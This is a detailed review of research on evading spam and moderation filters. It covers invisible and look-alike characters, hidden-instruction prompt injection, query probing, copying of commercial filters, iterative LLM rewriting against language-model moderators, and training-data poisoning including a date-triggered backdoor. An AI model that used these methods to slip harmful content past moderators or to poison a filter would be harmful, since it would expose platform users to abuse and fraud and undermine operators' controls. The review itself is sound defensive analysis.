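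The service will close on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, which offers no help with moving to a replacement. Jigsaw's stated reasons are that AI has advanced, demand for a standalone tool has fallen, and it is turning to other problems. Researchers will also lose a common target for their tests. Gröndahl and colleagues and Berezin and colleagues both tested padding on Perspective, and nobody will be able to repeat those tests after it closes.

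### Characters that nobody can see

In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) studied changes to text that a reader can't see. They used invisible characters, look-alike letters and two kinds of control character. One kind displays letters in a different order from the one in which they are stored. The other removes letters from the display but leaves them in the text that the software reads.

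Boucher and colleagues could make most of the models they tested practically useless with three such insertions. The attacks worked on commercial systems from Microsoft and Google and on open models from Facebook, IBM and Hugging Face, and an attacker did not need to know how a model worked. The researchers concluded that language software should clean its input before using it, as conventional software does.

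Criminals had already been using invisible characters. *Fall of Giants* (2021) describes a phishing method that the security company Avanan discovered in late 2018. Attackers put invisible characters in the middle of malicious web addresses, which got the addresses past the defences of Microsoft's Office 365. Talos later saw senders put invisible characters in brand names too.

Commercial moderation services were still vulnerable several years later. In *Toxicity Detection towards Adaptability to Changing Perturbations* (2024), disguising the text lowered the accuracy of Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service, two language models and several specialised classifiers by 10 to 45 percentage points. OpenAI's service was right only 50.77% of the time, about the rate of random guessing, on text with look-alike letters.

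Newer systems appear to do better. In the 2026 tests, a look-alike attack got 19% of harmful phrases past OpenAI's current moderation model and 10% past GPT-4o, its general-purpose model from 2024. The two studies used different texts, so the comparison with older systems is rough.

A laboratory result like this would matter less if messaging services removed strange characters before delivery. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, checked which disguises survived delivery to a real phone and used only those. They sent text messages from a newly registered SIM card to three phone apps with built-in spam filters, and submitted messages to three online spam-detection services.

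Every system missed more than 5% of ordinary spam and was vulnerable to disguised text. The new SIM card had no history, so the filters could use only the text. A mobile network can also check the sender and the volume of messages, so these results probably overstate how much spam would reach people.

Salman and colleagues then trained their own filters on disguised spam. The training protected the filters almost completely against new disguises of a similar kind, such as "gadren" for "garden", but much less against look-alike letters, such as a Cyrillic "а" in place of a Latin "a".

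Writers can disguise Arabic words by changing the dots on letters. Several letters share a basic shape and differ only in their dots, so a reader can often work out from context what a word with the wrong dots should be. *Evading Detection or Triggering False Alarms?* notes that social media users in conflict-affected regions alter the dots to evade moderation, and presents a program that does it automatically. In tests on Telegram messages and standard Arabic datasets, small changes significantly lowered the accuracy of both older neural classifiers and open language models such as Mistral. Removing unusual characters would not undo the change, because a letter with the wrong dots can be another Arabic letter.

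### Which words to disguise

Hotoğlu and colleagues tested six neural spam filters on about 6,700 emails, roughly half of them spam. To choose their targets, they asked one of the filters, an LSTM (a network that reads a text word by word), how strongly it associated each word with spam. They then altered about 30% of the letters in the selected words, or replaced the words altogether. The table gives each filter's accuracy as a percentage:

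| Filter | No attack | Letters swapped | Letters inserted | Words made unknown | Words replaced by synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 98.6 | 85.1 | 64.4 | 55.4 | 96.3 |
| LSTM with attention | 99.1 | 89.8 | 79.9 | 76.3 | 97.4 |
| Simple dense network | 98.4 | 89.8 | 79.4 | 81.1 | 96.8 |
| Convolutional network | 98.9 | 88.4 | 77.1 | 88.8 | 97.1 |
| Transformer | 97.2 | 90.1 | 85.4 | 85.6 | 96.6 |
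| DistilBERT | 97.3 | 72.7 | 63.7 | 55.4 | 93.8 |

Since about half of the emails were legitimate, an accuracy of 55% means nearly all the spam got through. DistilBERT, a transformer pretrained on a large body of general text, did as badly as the LSTM. Replacing words with synonyms had little effect, partly because many of the selected words had none.

The choice of words mattered more than the method of misspelling them. When the researchers instead selected words by a filter's attention to each, inserting letters lowered the LSTM's accuracy only to 95.9%. If an attacker doesn't know which words the filter relies on, most of the misspellings will have little effect.

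Adding a whole legitimate sentence to each spam email left five of the six filters at least 91% accurate. The convolutional network's accuracy fell to 59%, but its errors were in the opposite direction from the other filters', so that figure may come from a different attack. Adding a spam sentence to legitimate email lowered accuracy more, to 56% for the transformer.

The study's main weakness is that nobody checked whether people could still read the altered emails. In the paper's example, deleting 30% of the letters turns "localhost" into "lclhst", and inserting a similar number turns it into "loscahblhost". Readers might cope with one such word in a sentence, but probably not with an email full of them. The figures are therefore an upper limit on what these attacks could achieve.

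### A text encoder that tolerates misspelling

One defense is to stop depending on a fixed vocabulary. *RETVec* (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the text encoder that Google added to Gmail's spam filter. The encoder reads up to 16 characters of each word, writes each character's Unicode number in binary, and passes the result through a small neural network. The output is an embedding of 256 numbers, which the spam classifier uses in place of a token. Any string of characters has an embedding, including words that a fixed vocabulary would lack.

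Google trained the network to give a word and its misspellings similar embeddings. The researchers started with 88.8 million distinct words from 157 languages and added nearly 9 million random strings. They made 20 versions of each, and in 16 of them altered up to a quarter of the word by deleting, inserting, replacing or swapping letters. They then trained the network on pairs of versions of the same word, adjusting its weights to bring the pair's embeddings closer together and push those of different words apart.

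Bursztein and colleagues then tested the encoder, RETVec, on 1,000 news texts, using three programs that alter letters to fool a classifier. The attacks succeeded 71.3% of the time against a classifier with SentencePiece, a common tokenizer that cuts words into pieces, and 44.8% of the time against the same type of classifier with RETVec.

With only the binary characters and no trained network, the rate was 45.6%. So nearly all the protection in this test came from reading characters directly, rather than from the training on misspellings. The training helped more with random typing errors.

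Google announced that RETVec had improved Gmail's spam detection rate by 38%, reduced false positives by 19.4% and cut the model's use of Google's specialised AI chips by 83%. The 38% can't be an increase in the amount of spam caught, because Gmail was already catching nearly all of it.

The RETVec paper describes what seems to be the same result more clearly. At a fixed false-positive rate of 0.80%, the new model caught 38% of the spam that the old one had missed, which raised recall by about half a percentage point. These figures imply that the share of spam missed fell from about 1.3% to 0.8%, which is still a worthwhile gain for a service as large as Gmail. But they cover all of Google's test mail, so they don't show how much better the filter became at catching disguised words.

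### Invisible characters in mass phishing

*ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026) describes how Microsoft researchers discovered the phishing campaign that put invisible characters inside words such as "funding". They had been searching email for prompt injection, in which a message contains instructions for any language model that reads it. Attackers can write such instructions in a little-used block of Unicode that contains an invisible copy of the English alphabet. The first version of the search also caught emails containing the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, because those emojis use the same characters.

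The corrected search found about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. The new messages offered business loans and credit, and contained no hidden instructions. About 96% of the flagged messages came from senders with interchangeable finance-themed names. These senders stopped almost completely at weekends, were busiest on 26 February, and largely gave up the technique after 15 May.

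These figures count messages that contained the invisible characters, and don't show how many reached an inbox because of them. The trick may have achieved little. Other layers of Microsoft's filter flagged nearly all the messages anyway. ActiveCampaign, the legitimate marketing service that sent most of them, told Microsoft that its own moderation system gave the same result with or without the characters.

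The campaign also began before the senders adopted the technique and continued after they dropped it. Their dropping it suggests that it was not working well, although they may have done so because filters had learned to detect it.

Ordinary email almost never contains invisible characters from this block except in those three flags, so Microsoft treats any other use of them as a strong sign of spam.

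### Words in pictures

Microsoft's filter can also take a picture of an email as the recipient would see it and use software to read the text in the picture. Invisible characters don't appear in the picture, so the software reads "funding" as a normal word.

Defenders first used text-reading software in the mid-2000s, against the image spam that Biggio and Roli describe. Spammers countered with visual noise, which makes the software misread letters. Every misread letter produces a misspelled word, which causes the same problem for the spam filter as "gadren".

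The noise also makes the spammer's advertisement harder for people to read. A picture of an ordinary email avoids the noise because the defender's own software produces the picture, and the text in it is normally clean.

### Meaning carried by layout

Even software that reads text perfectly would miss a message that depends on emphasis. For example, a friendly hotel review might have a few scattered words highlighted in yellow that together form an insult. A person would notice them at once, but a text filter receives a long, mostly pleasant review without the highlighting, and so with nothing to link those words.

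*What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* is the most thorough test of this idea. The researchers mixed harmful phrases of up to ten words into positive reviews of hotels, films, restaurants and products, using 108 combinations of position, style and ways of splitting the words. In a first survey, 120 people compared the combinations for readability. In a second, 250 people looked at the best 21 on their phones and typed out any harmful words they found. The researchers kept the ten combinations in which at least 80% of participants could recognise the harmful words.

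They then tested 13 moderation systems, and the table shows results for six. The first two columns cover hateful phrases before and after the researchers applied the most readable layout, which 92% of participants recognised. The last column covers all types of harmful phrase after a standard program altered their letters.

| System | Unaltered hateful phrases detected | Detected in disguised layout, one try | All harmful phrases detected after letter changes |
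|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 78% | 2% | 68% |
| OpenAI moderation model | 96% | 3% | 82% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 87% | 12% | 67% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 91% | 0% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 4% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 12% | 95% |

The language models detected phrases with altered letters well but did poorly when the layout was changed. The headline result, over 86% human recognition with less than 1% detection, is more extreme than the results in the table. It counts an attack as successful if any of up to three versions of a phrase gets through. The recognition figure comes from the surveys, which measured how readable each layout was; people were not shown every text that passed a filter.

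Mixing harmful words into a pleasant review, without any formatting, got about 70% of the phrases past Perspective, so much of the effect comes from the padding. Highlighting raised this to 99%. It isn't obvious why highlighting would affect a filter that processes only text, unless formatting codes reached the filter along with the words. Highlighting is more important for helping people find the message.

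People in an ordinary feed might find harmful language less often. The researchers had warned participants about it and asked them to look for it, which they acknowledge probably made people more alert. Other groups, shown only harmless texts, reported harmful content about 3% of the time, so participants were not simply answering "yes" to everything. The general-purpose models in the table are well behind the best ones available by late 2026, which may do better.

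An attacker also needs a platform that allows the formatting. The researchers list X and Discord as supporting highlighting, bold, colour and circled letters, and YouTube as supporting only bold and circled letters. Reddit's highlighting is grey instead of the yellow they had tested, so they left it out. Without highlighting, the attack could still reach 100% evasion in three tries, with 84% recognition. If a platform removed all formatting, an attacker could use capital letters instead, which about 80% of people recognised in one layout.

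The researchers queried the moderation systems directly and posted nothing on a live platform. A live platform can also consider the account's history and reports from other users who can read the highlighted insult.

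## Probing a filter to find what it lets through

A spammer who can see what happens to each test message can search systematically for words to add or disguise. They change one word, send the message, keep the change if it helped, and try another. This works even if the spammer knows nothing about how the filter was built. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, call this an exploratory attack and add that an attacker can also use a filter's responses to infer confidential information about its training data.

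### The cheapest message that passes

In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek asked how many test messages an attacker needs to find what a filter lets through. Earlier theory had assumed the attacker knew the filter perfectly. Lowd and Meek's attacker starts with one message the filter blocks and one it accepts, and can submit others to see which get through.

Getting some message through is trivial, since the attacker already has one that passes. But an innocent note about a meeting sells nothing. Lowd and Meek therefore gave every message a cost, which measures how far it departs from the spammer's ideal sales pitch:

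cost = a₁ × (change to feature 1) + a₂ × (change to feature 2) + …

Each a measures how much the attacker loses by changing one feature. Removing the product's name would damage the pitch more than removing most other words, so its a would be higher. In the simplest version every a is 1, and the total is the number of words that the spammer adds, removes or disguises. The attacker wants the message with the lowest total among those that the filter accepts.

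The main results concern linear filters, which add up a fixed weight for each feature, as naive Bayes does. Suppose first that features can take any value, as word counts roughly can. The attacker changes the blocked message into the accepted one, one feature at a time, until the filter's decision flips. The last feature changed must affect the decision, so the attacker adjusts it in smaller and smaller steps until the message is almost exactly on the threshold. The attacker can then work out the weight of each other feature from how much it must change to flip the decision. The best attack changes only one feature, the one with the most weight relative to how much the attacker minds changing it. Repeating a single word to get past POPFile was an attack of this form.

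Most spam filters at the time of the study recorded only whether a word was present, which makes the problem harder. Lowd and Meek proved that even determining whether a given word can ever affect the decision is NP-complete, so no known method solves it quickly in every case. But a spammer doesn't need to know that about every word. If all changes count equally, a simple procedure finds a message that gets through with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

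The procedure starts from the accepted message and works back towards the sales pitch. It undoes each change that the message doesn't need in order to pass, then looks for any two changes that it can replace with one. For example, the score of "Winner! Claim today." has to fall by about 4.5 units (in base-2 logarithms) to pass a threshold of 0.9. Suppose three added words, each worth 1.6 units, get it through. All three are needed, but a word worth 3.5 could replace two of them. The procedure stops when no such swap works. The final message then has at most twice as many changes as necessary, because if a passing message had fewer than half as many, its best change would be worth more than the two weakest changes in the current message combined and could replace them.

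The number of queries grows as a fixed power of the number of features, instead of doubling with each extra feature. Lowd and Meek tested the search on the two Hotmail filters from their good-word experiments, running it 1,000 times for each filter and word list. With a list of 1,000 common English words, the typical successful search took 25,000 queries against naive Bayes and ended with 34 changed words, while against the maximum entropy filter it took 10,000 queries and ended with 12. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, it took 261,000 queries and ended with 23 changes against naive Bayes, and took 119,000 and ended with 10 against maximum entropy. No result changed more than 1.5 times the minimum number of words. In 16% of the naive Bayes runs and 28% of the maximum entropy runs, the attacker never found a starting point, because the experiment allowed changes only to words in the body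 of the email.

These are large numbers of test messages. Lowd and Meek count 100,000 messages as a large spam campaign, which makes the attack feasible with the short word list but not with the full dictionary. Nobody could send 10,000 versions of one insult from an ordinary social media account without attracting attention. The theory shows that secrecy can give a linear filter only limited protection, but an attacker in practice needs better feedback or a better starting guess.

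*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) extended the result beyond linear filters to any filter for which either the blocked or the accepted messages form a convex region, one with no dents or holes. It also showed that an attacker can find a passing message close to the one they want to send without working out the filter's weights or the full shape of its boundary. Some filters resist this kind of search. Lowd and Meek give the example of a filter, impractical for email, that accepts exactly two messages. An attacker who knows the first can find the second only by luck or by trying every possible message.

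Both papers assume that the filter does not change during the attack. Lowd and Meek left open whether what an attacker learns by probing a filter would still be useful after the operator retrained it.

### Copying the filter

An attacker can avoid sending a filter thousands of versions of the same message by building a substitute for the filter. They collect a varied set of messages, record the filter's output for each, and train their own model to reproduce those outputs. They can then test as many versions as they like on the substitute, in private, and send only the most promising ones to the real filter.

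An attacker's copy of a filter doesn't need the same design or training data as the original, because the attacker can use the original's outputs as labels. Scores make better labels than yes-or-no decisions. Messages scored 0.55 and 0.99 would both be labeled "blocked", but the difference between their scores helps the copy learn which words matter.

Will Pearce and Nick Landers, security researchers at Silent Break Security, did this to a commercial email filter in 2019. The filter's maker, Proofpoint, recorded spam scores in message headers, the technical lines that mail programs usually hide. In *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, Pearce and Landers (2019) published the scored data they had collected and code for building what they called a "copy-cat" model.

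PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion* describes the steps of the attack, reprinting a case record from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The email headers contained several scores, and the researchers picked the one that best reflected the others. It ran from about 1 to 999, with higher numbers for safer mail. They trained a neural network to predict this score from the words in each email, ignoring word order, and then searched the network for the most influential words. "Calculation" and "asset" raised the score, while "software" and "unsub" lowered it. They used this to write malicious emails that got higher scores from the real system.

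The finding entered the public register of software flaws as CVE-2019-20634. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) accepts that all versions of its Email Protection product were affected, but argues that the attack would achieve little because the copied score was an interim figure that the product did not use directly to block spam. Proofpoint also updated its spam rules every five minutes, and most customers used a newer engine that adjusted scoring in real time and separately for each recipient. The company rated the flaw 3.7 out of 10, or "low".

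According to the reply, an outsider could get scores by writing to an address that didn't exist, because a customer's mail server might return the message with the headers attached. Proofpoint advised customers to have the filter reject such mail before it reached the mail server. They could also stop adding the score header, though many used it to see how the filter had rated their mail.

The case is good evidence that outsiders could copy part of a commercial filter from information the filter exposed, but weak evidence about how much malicious mail would have reached an inbox. The case record gives no delivery rate, and Proofpoint's reply reports no test of the suggested words against all its engines together. The severity rating reflects only a small loss of confidential information, so it can't be used to estimate how many emails the leak might help through.

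Proofpoint's best argument is the second engine, provided that the same changes don't also fool it. Its point that the score was only an interim one matters less if that score closely tracks the final decision. Five-minute updates help against a campaign the company has already spotted, but a word like "calculation" probably doesn't lose its association with office mail that quickly.

A system with several parts can still fail through one of them. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) studied how Gmail checks for malicious software. Because thorough scanning is slow and resource-intensive, Gmail first uses a learned classifier to identify a file's type, which affects the checks that follow. Working with Gmail staff, the researchers fooled this classifier and so got malware samples past the entire system. Proofpoint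 describes its engines as working together on spam, which should be safer than having one engine's output determine what the next examines.

### Hate written and revised by machine

Probing and copying also work on hate-speech classifiers, and language models can write the messages. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 7,838 texts about 34 identity groups from six language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for *HateBench*. Three of the researchers labelled the texts, 3,641 of them as hateful. The team then ran eight classifiers on the collection.

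The better classifiers did reasonably well, with F1 scores of 0.82 for Perspective, 0.85 for OpenAI's moderation service, and 0.86 for TweetHate, an open model trained on Twitter posts. All eight classifiers did better on most of the machine-written text than on a comparison set of human posts, but they did worse on text from GPT-4 than on text from GPT-3.5. Perspective's F1 score fell from 0.88 to 0.62.

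Much of this seems to be a problem of false positives, though Shen and colleagues present it as a failure to recognise hate from newer models. Swearing appeared in 53% of GPT-4's non-hateful texts, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's, and Perspective classified only 46% of GPT-4's non-hateful texts correctly. The result is stronger evidence that classifiers react to swearing than that GPT-4 is especially good at hiding hatred.

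The attacks are more worrying. The researchers took 120 hateful texts that Perspective, OpenAI's service and TweetHate had all caught, and ran five rewriting programs on them. Most of these programs remove each word in turn, measure how far the score falls, then alter the most influential words until the text passes. The table gives the range across the three classifiers. For the last column, the researchers read a sample of the altered texts to check whether they were still as hateful and aimed at the same group.

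| Type of change | Texts that passed | Average queries per text | Altered texts still equally hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspellings | 73–78% | 82–126 | 76–88% |
| Misspellings and synonyms | 78–85% | 131–194 | 85–100% |
| Synonyms from a dictionary | 88–93% | 456–504 | 71–83% |
| Similar words that fit the context | 97–98% | 207–329 | 73–93% |
| Paraphrase of the whole text | 82–94% | 11–19 | 35–44% |

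Paraphrasing needed very few queries, but more than half of the paraphrases were no longer equally hateful, so its real success rate is less than half the rate in the second column. The programs that changed single words sometimes failed in the same way, by replacing the name of the group under attack. When Shen and colleagues barred the most successful program from changing those names, fewer texts passed Perspective (85% instead of 97%), but nearly all of them stayed hateful. Multiplying the share that passed by the share that stayed hateful gives a success rate of about 81%, up from 71%. These figures are approximate because the samples were small and the researchers judged the texts themselves.

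The attacker in this experiment received a score for every version. A person posting on a social media site normally learns only whether the post stays up, and may have to wait to find out. Without scores, the attacker would need many more queries.

Shen and colleagues also built copies of the three classifiers, using about 5,800 texts and the classifiers' outputs for them. The copies agreed with the originals on 93% to 96% of other texts from the same collection. Messages altered to fool a copy nearly always did so, but only 21% to 50% of them also fooled the original. Agreement on ordinary texts is evidently a poor guide to agreement on altered ones. The attack stops altering a message as soon as it crosses the copy's threshold, so a small difference between the two models is enough for the original to still flag it.

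Even so, a copy saves queries. Getting a message past Perspective directly took about 340 queries per success, so fewer than 20 successes would take as many queries as the 5,800 needed to train a copy. Once the copy is trained, each attempt requires only one post. A copy trained on just 100 texts still got 23% of messages past TweetHate, compared with 50% for the full version.

### Twelve rounds against a language model

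Many platforms now use language-model moderators, which can give a reason for each decision. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, Alibaba, August 2026) measured what an attacker can do with those reasons.

Jian and colleagues began with 5,002 Chinese messages that had escaped moderation on shopping, social media and local-service platforms and that users later reported. The messages covered pornography, abuse, spam, gambling and fraud, and advertisements that lure customers off the platform. Their writers had disguised the meaning, for example by using words that sound alike or splitting Chinese characters into their parts. The researchers sorted the messages into 229 groups, each containing messages with similar meanings and disguises.

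For each group, a language model rewrote the messages according to a shared strategy. The moderator under test allowed or blocked each rewrite and gave a reason. A second model compared each rewrite with the original and rated how much of the harmful meaning was still recognisable. A third model read all the results, including the moderator's reasons, and proposed a new strategy, which replaced the old one only if it scored higher. The process ran for up to 12 rounds, and most of the gains came in the early ones. A rewrite counted as a success only if the moderator allowed it and the second model still found the harmful meaning.

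| Moderator | Missed before rewriting | Success after 12 rounds | Success on abusive content |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% | 46.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% | 48.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% | 57.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% | 62.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% | 71.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% | 73.1% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% | 78.6% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% | 62.5% |

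Abuse was the hardest category to get through, perhaps because an insult must still read as one, while an advertisement only has to convey a phone number or account name. The 62.5% figure covers swearing and personal attacks as well as discriminatory language, so it does not measure hateful content alone. Smaller open models did worse overall, at 91%, and training them on 5,000 labelled examples from a real platform barely helped.

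The 80.3% figure comes from the hardest cases, messages that had all beaten a platform's moderation already, so it doesn't estimate the share of all harmful posts that would get past these models. The models missed 38% of these messages even before any rewriting. The researchers also told each moderator to let a message through when the evidence was insufficient. That probably raised both figures, but it can't explain the increase between them, since the instructions didn't change. The study did not measure false positives, so it can't show whether a stricter moderator would have been usable.

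The automatic judging can both undercount and overcount successful attacks. When people checked 438 rewrites that had passed moderation, they found harm in 84% of those the comparison model had called harmful and in 77% of those it had rejected. This suggests that the scoring undercounts successes, as Jian and colleagues say. But it may also overcount them, because the comparison model was given the original message with the rewrite, while someone scrolling through a feed sees only the rewrite and may not recognise a disguised insult or phone number without being told what to look for.

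Success depended heavily on the rewriting model. The main rewriter, an experimental version of DeepSeek's V3.2, had a 73% success rate against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Qwen3-32B reached 40%, hardly more than the 37% that Gemini missed without any rewriting. GPT-5.5 reached 12%, mostly because it refused, gave warnings or wrote harmless text. The headline figure therefore depends on an attacker having a capable model that will comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since the test, which may be better moderators, but attackers will have better rewriters too.

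Jian and colleagues also tested rewrites developed against one moderator on another, without further changes, and between 49% and 55% succeeded. The three moderators in that test had already missed 32% to 37% of the messages before rewriting, so the rewrites added only about 14 to 21 percentage points. Still, an attacker could practise on a publicly available language model without ever probing the platform's own model.

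### Giving attackers less to work with

All these attacks get easier with more feedback, so an operator can make them harder by revealing less. It can hide scores, as Proofpoint's customers could by removing a header, and withhold a moderator's detailed reasons from the person who wrote the post. It can also limit how often an account may post. At 50 posts a day, the 329 queries that the best attack needed against Perspective would take nearly a week. An attacker with many accounts can avoid that limit, so Shen and colleagues recommend watching for large numbers of very similar queries, especially while an attacker is collecting outputs to train a copy.

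Another option is to make the filter's decisions partly random, so that the attacker can't tell whether a change helped. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) describes a mathematical analysis in which the defender's best policy tended to be either to randomise evenly between classifiers, regardless of their accuracy, or not to randomise at all. Neither is attractive on a social media platform, where random decisions would mean removing one person's post and leaving up an identical one.

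Honest users also want feedback, which is a problem for all these measures. Somebody whose lawful post disappears wants to know which part caused the removal, and in some places has a legal right to a reason. Without one, they can't correct the post or argue that the filter misclassified it. Many will change a word or two and post again, as an attacker would. A system that looks for repeated, nearly identical attempts will catch some of these users, probably including people whose ordinary vocabulary the classifier already misjudges.

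A platform can tell a user which rule a post broke without revealing the filter's score or highlighting the words that triggered it. This gives an attacker much less help than a score or a highlighted word would, because the answer stays the same from one attempt to the next until the post gets through. It also gives an honest user less help, especially when the rule is "hateful conduct" and the user can't tell which sentence triggered the filter.

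## Corrupting the examples and reports a filter learns from

Hiding a filter's scores doesn't stop an attacker who can change the filter itself. Spam and ordinary mail keep changing, so operators retrain their filters regularly, perhaps every week, adding the messages users have marked as spam or not spam since the last round. Some operators instead train on the filter's own classifications. Either way, strangers, including spammers, write much of the training data.

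An attacker can make the filter miss spam by marking spam as "not spam" from accounts they control. They can also make it block good mail without any false labels, by sending spam full of ordinary words that the recipient correctly labels as spam. Such a message looks like padded spam, but its sender wants the filter to learn from it as spam.

### Turning ordinary words into evidence of spam

In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes this way in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. They assumed that an organisation retrains the filter on all its incoming mail, that the attacker controls the body of an email but not its headers, and that every attack email enters the training data as spam.

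Apart from an adjustment for rare words, SpamBayes scores each word like this:

word's score = share of spam containing it ÷ (share of spam containing it + share of legitimate mail containing it)

Suppose the training data has 5,000 messages of each type, and "agenda" appears in 20 of the spam messages (0.4%) and 80 of the legitimate ones (1.6%). Its score is 0.4 ÷ 2.0 = 0.2, so the word counts as evidence that a message is legitimate. The attacker then sends 101 emails that each contain an entire dictionary. "Agenda" now appears in 121 of 5,101 spam messages, or 2.4%, and its score rises to about 0.6. The scores of all the other words in the dictionary rise too, and rarer words' scores rise more, so ordinary mail starts to look like spam.

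The researchers tested this "dictionary attack" on 10,000 emails, half of them spam. The more effective of their two word lists contained the 90,000 most common words in a collection of internet discussion posts, which include slang and misspellings that a dictionary leaves out. When attack emails made up 1% of the training messages, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. A user who has to search for a third of their legitimate mail will probably turn the filter off, which lets in all the spam.

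The attack is less subtle than the 1% figure suggests, because each attack email is enormous. When attack emails made up 2% of the messages, they contained 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail. An operator could check for emails of that size, although Nelson and colleagues thought attackers could adapt.

### Keeping one email from its recipient

The same paper describes a "focused attack", which uses shorter emails to block one message. The researchers imagine a contractor who wants to stop a customer from receiving a rival's bid. The contractor sends the customer spam containing words the bid is likely to contain, such as the names of the rival company, its products and its employees. By the time the bid arrives, the filter treats those words as signs of spam.

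Nelson and colleagues chose 20 legitimate emails at random as targets and added 300 attack emails to a training set of 5,000 messages. A well-informed attacker kept the target out of the inbox 90% of the time. An attacker who could guess only 30% of the target's words changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets. Guessing a few words is often enough because the spam scores of those words rise a lot, while the scores of the others fall only slightly. The attack needed many messages. With 100 attack emails and half the words guessed, it succeeded 32% of the time.

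An attacker who can change labels directly may also need few changes to alter how a filter classifies one item. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) estimated how many training labels an attacker would have to flip to make a linear classifier mislabel a chosen item. For the most vulnerable of 15 public datasets, the average was about 3% of the labels. In a collection of thousands of handwritten digits, flipping two labels was enough to make the classifier label one particular 0 as a 4.

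Nelson and colleagues proposed two defences. The first, Reject On Negative Impact, tests how each new email would affect the filter before accepting it as training data. It trains a small filter on 20 messages, with and without the new email, and compares the two versions on 50 other messages. It repeats this five times and discards the email if adding it harms the filter too much. On average, each dictionary email made the filter misjudge at least 6.8 more of the legitimate messages, compared with at most 4.4 for ordinary spam. The defence rejected every dictionary email and none of 120 ordinary spam messages.

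It could not recognise the focused attack, because the only email the attack harms has not arrived yet. Checking the labels wouldn't help either, since the attack emails really are spam. *SAGE* (2026), a study of how to clean poisoned training data, points out that correctly labelled poison generally passes inspections that would immediately catch a flipped label.

The second defence resets the filter's thresholds after each round of training. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so higher thresholds might still separate them. In a preliminary test, the filter no longer classified any legitimate mail as spam, and labelled only a moderate amount "unsure". But it labelled almost all the spam "unsure", even when attack emails were only 1% of the training data, so users would have had to sort it themselves.

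### Whether spammers really do this

Two years before these experiments, Graham-Cumming (2006) reviewed the evidence in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* and was not very worried. He noticed that opinions tended to follow commercial interests. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other kinds of filter, said poisoning worked against Bayesian filters, while Process Software, which sold a Bayesian filter, said it had little effect.

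Much of the research in the review concerns padding, then also called poisoning. The clearest example of an attack on training was a 2004 experiment by Stern, Mason and Shepherd, who added common English words to the spam used for training and testing. The filter's precision fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another, because it started to mistake legitimate mail for spam.

Graham-Cumming also tried a new attack on a filter that retrained itself on its own classifications. He sent it spam messages whose bodies contained only a random eight-letter word. Each message increased the spam total without adding any familiar spam words, so words like "winner" appeared in a shrinking share of spam and became weaker evidence. The attack worked, but it took 341,700 extra messages to get 101 of 3,417 real spams delivered. An operator could also defeat it by deleting rare words from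 the filter's records.

Graham-Cumming concluded that poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable". The dictionary attack weakens the claim that poisoning is impractical, since about a hundred emails could ruin a filter, although they did so by making it block good mail instead of letting spam through. The claim that poisoning is defeatable holds for the dictionary attack but not for the focused one. None of these experiments could show whether spammers were poisoning filters in practice.

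In 2018, Bursztein reported that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. These attacks had the opposite aim from those on SpamBayes and used false "not spam" labels, which Nelson and colleagues had excluded from their experiments.

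So spammers think poisoning is worth trying, but there is no public evidence that it worked on Gmail. Bursztein doesn't say how many accounts or false reports were involved, or how many of those reports ended up in the training data. He also doesn't say whether the classifier became less accurate or whether more spam reached inboxes.

He does recommend three safeguards:

- Limit how much of the training data any small group of users or internet addresses can supply, for example by giving less weight to each further report from the same person.
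- Run the new classifier alongside the old one on the same mail before release, and look for unexpected changes.
- Keep a "golden dataset" of known attacks and normal messages that every new classifier must get right.

### Kaspersky's attack on its own filter

The security company Kaspersky tested checks of this kind after poisoning one of its own models, DeepQuarantine. This neural network holds back suspicious emails so that the rest of the company's anti-spam system has time to write new rules and scan the emails again. It looks only at technical headers, using their order, the name of the mail program and the Message-ID, a code that identifies each email. Other parts of the system label its training data automatically.

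An attacker who wanted to block a rival company's mail could therefore send obvious spam with headers imitating that company's. The system would label the messages as spam, and DeepQuarantine would learn to associate such headers with spam. *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?*, published on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, describes three versions of this attack. The researchers simulated them by adding imitation headers to the training and test data.

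In the first version, the model became very likely to quarantine the company's real mail once poisoned emails exceeded about 5% of the training data. With 100 million training emails, an attacker would have to send more than 5 million messages, which Kaspersky's monitoring would probably notice.

The second version added a backdoor, a marker that causes the wrong decision only when present. Some mail programs write the time into the Message-ID, so the researchers put the new model's planned release date in the poisoned headers. The attack then needed only 0.1% of the data, or 100,000 messages out of 100 million. An outsider probably wouldn't know the release date, so the third version used a date a year later.

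The model's precision and recall stayed almost the same throughout, because one company's mail is a tiny part of the total. The test data also contained the same poisoned examples as the training data, so predictions the model had learned from the attacker were scored as correct.

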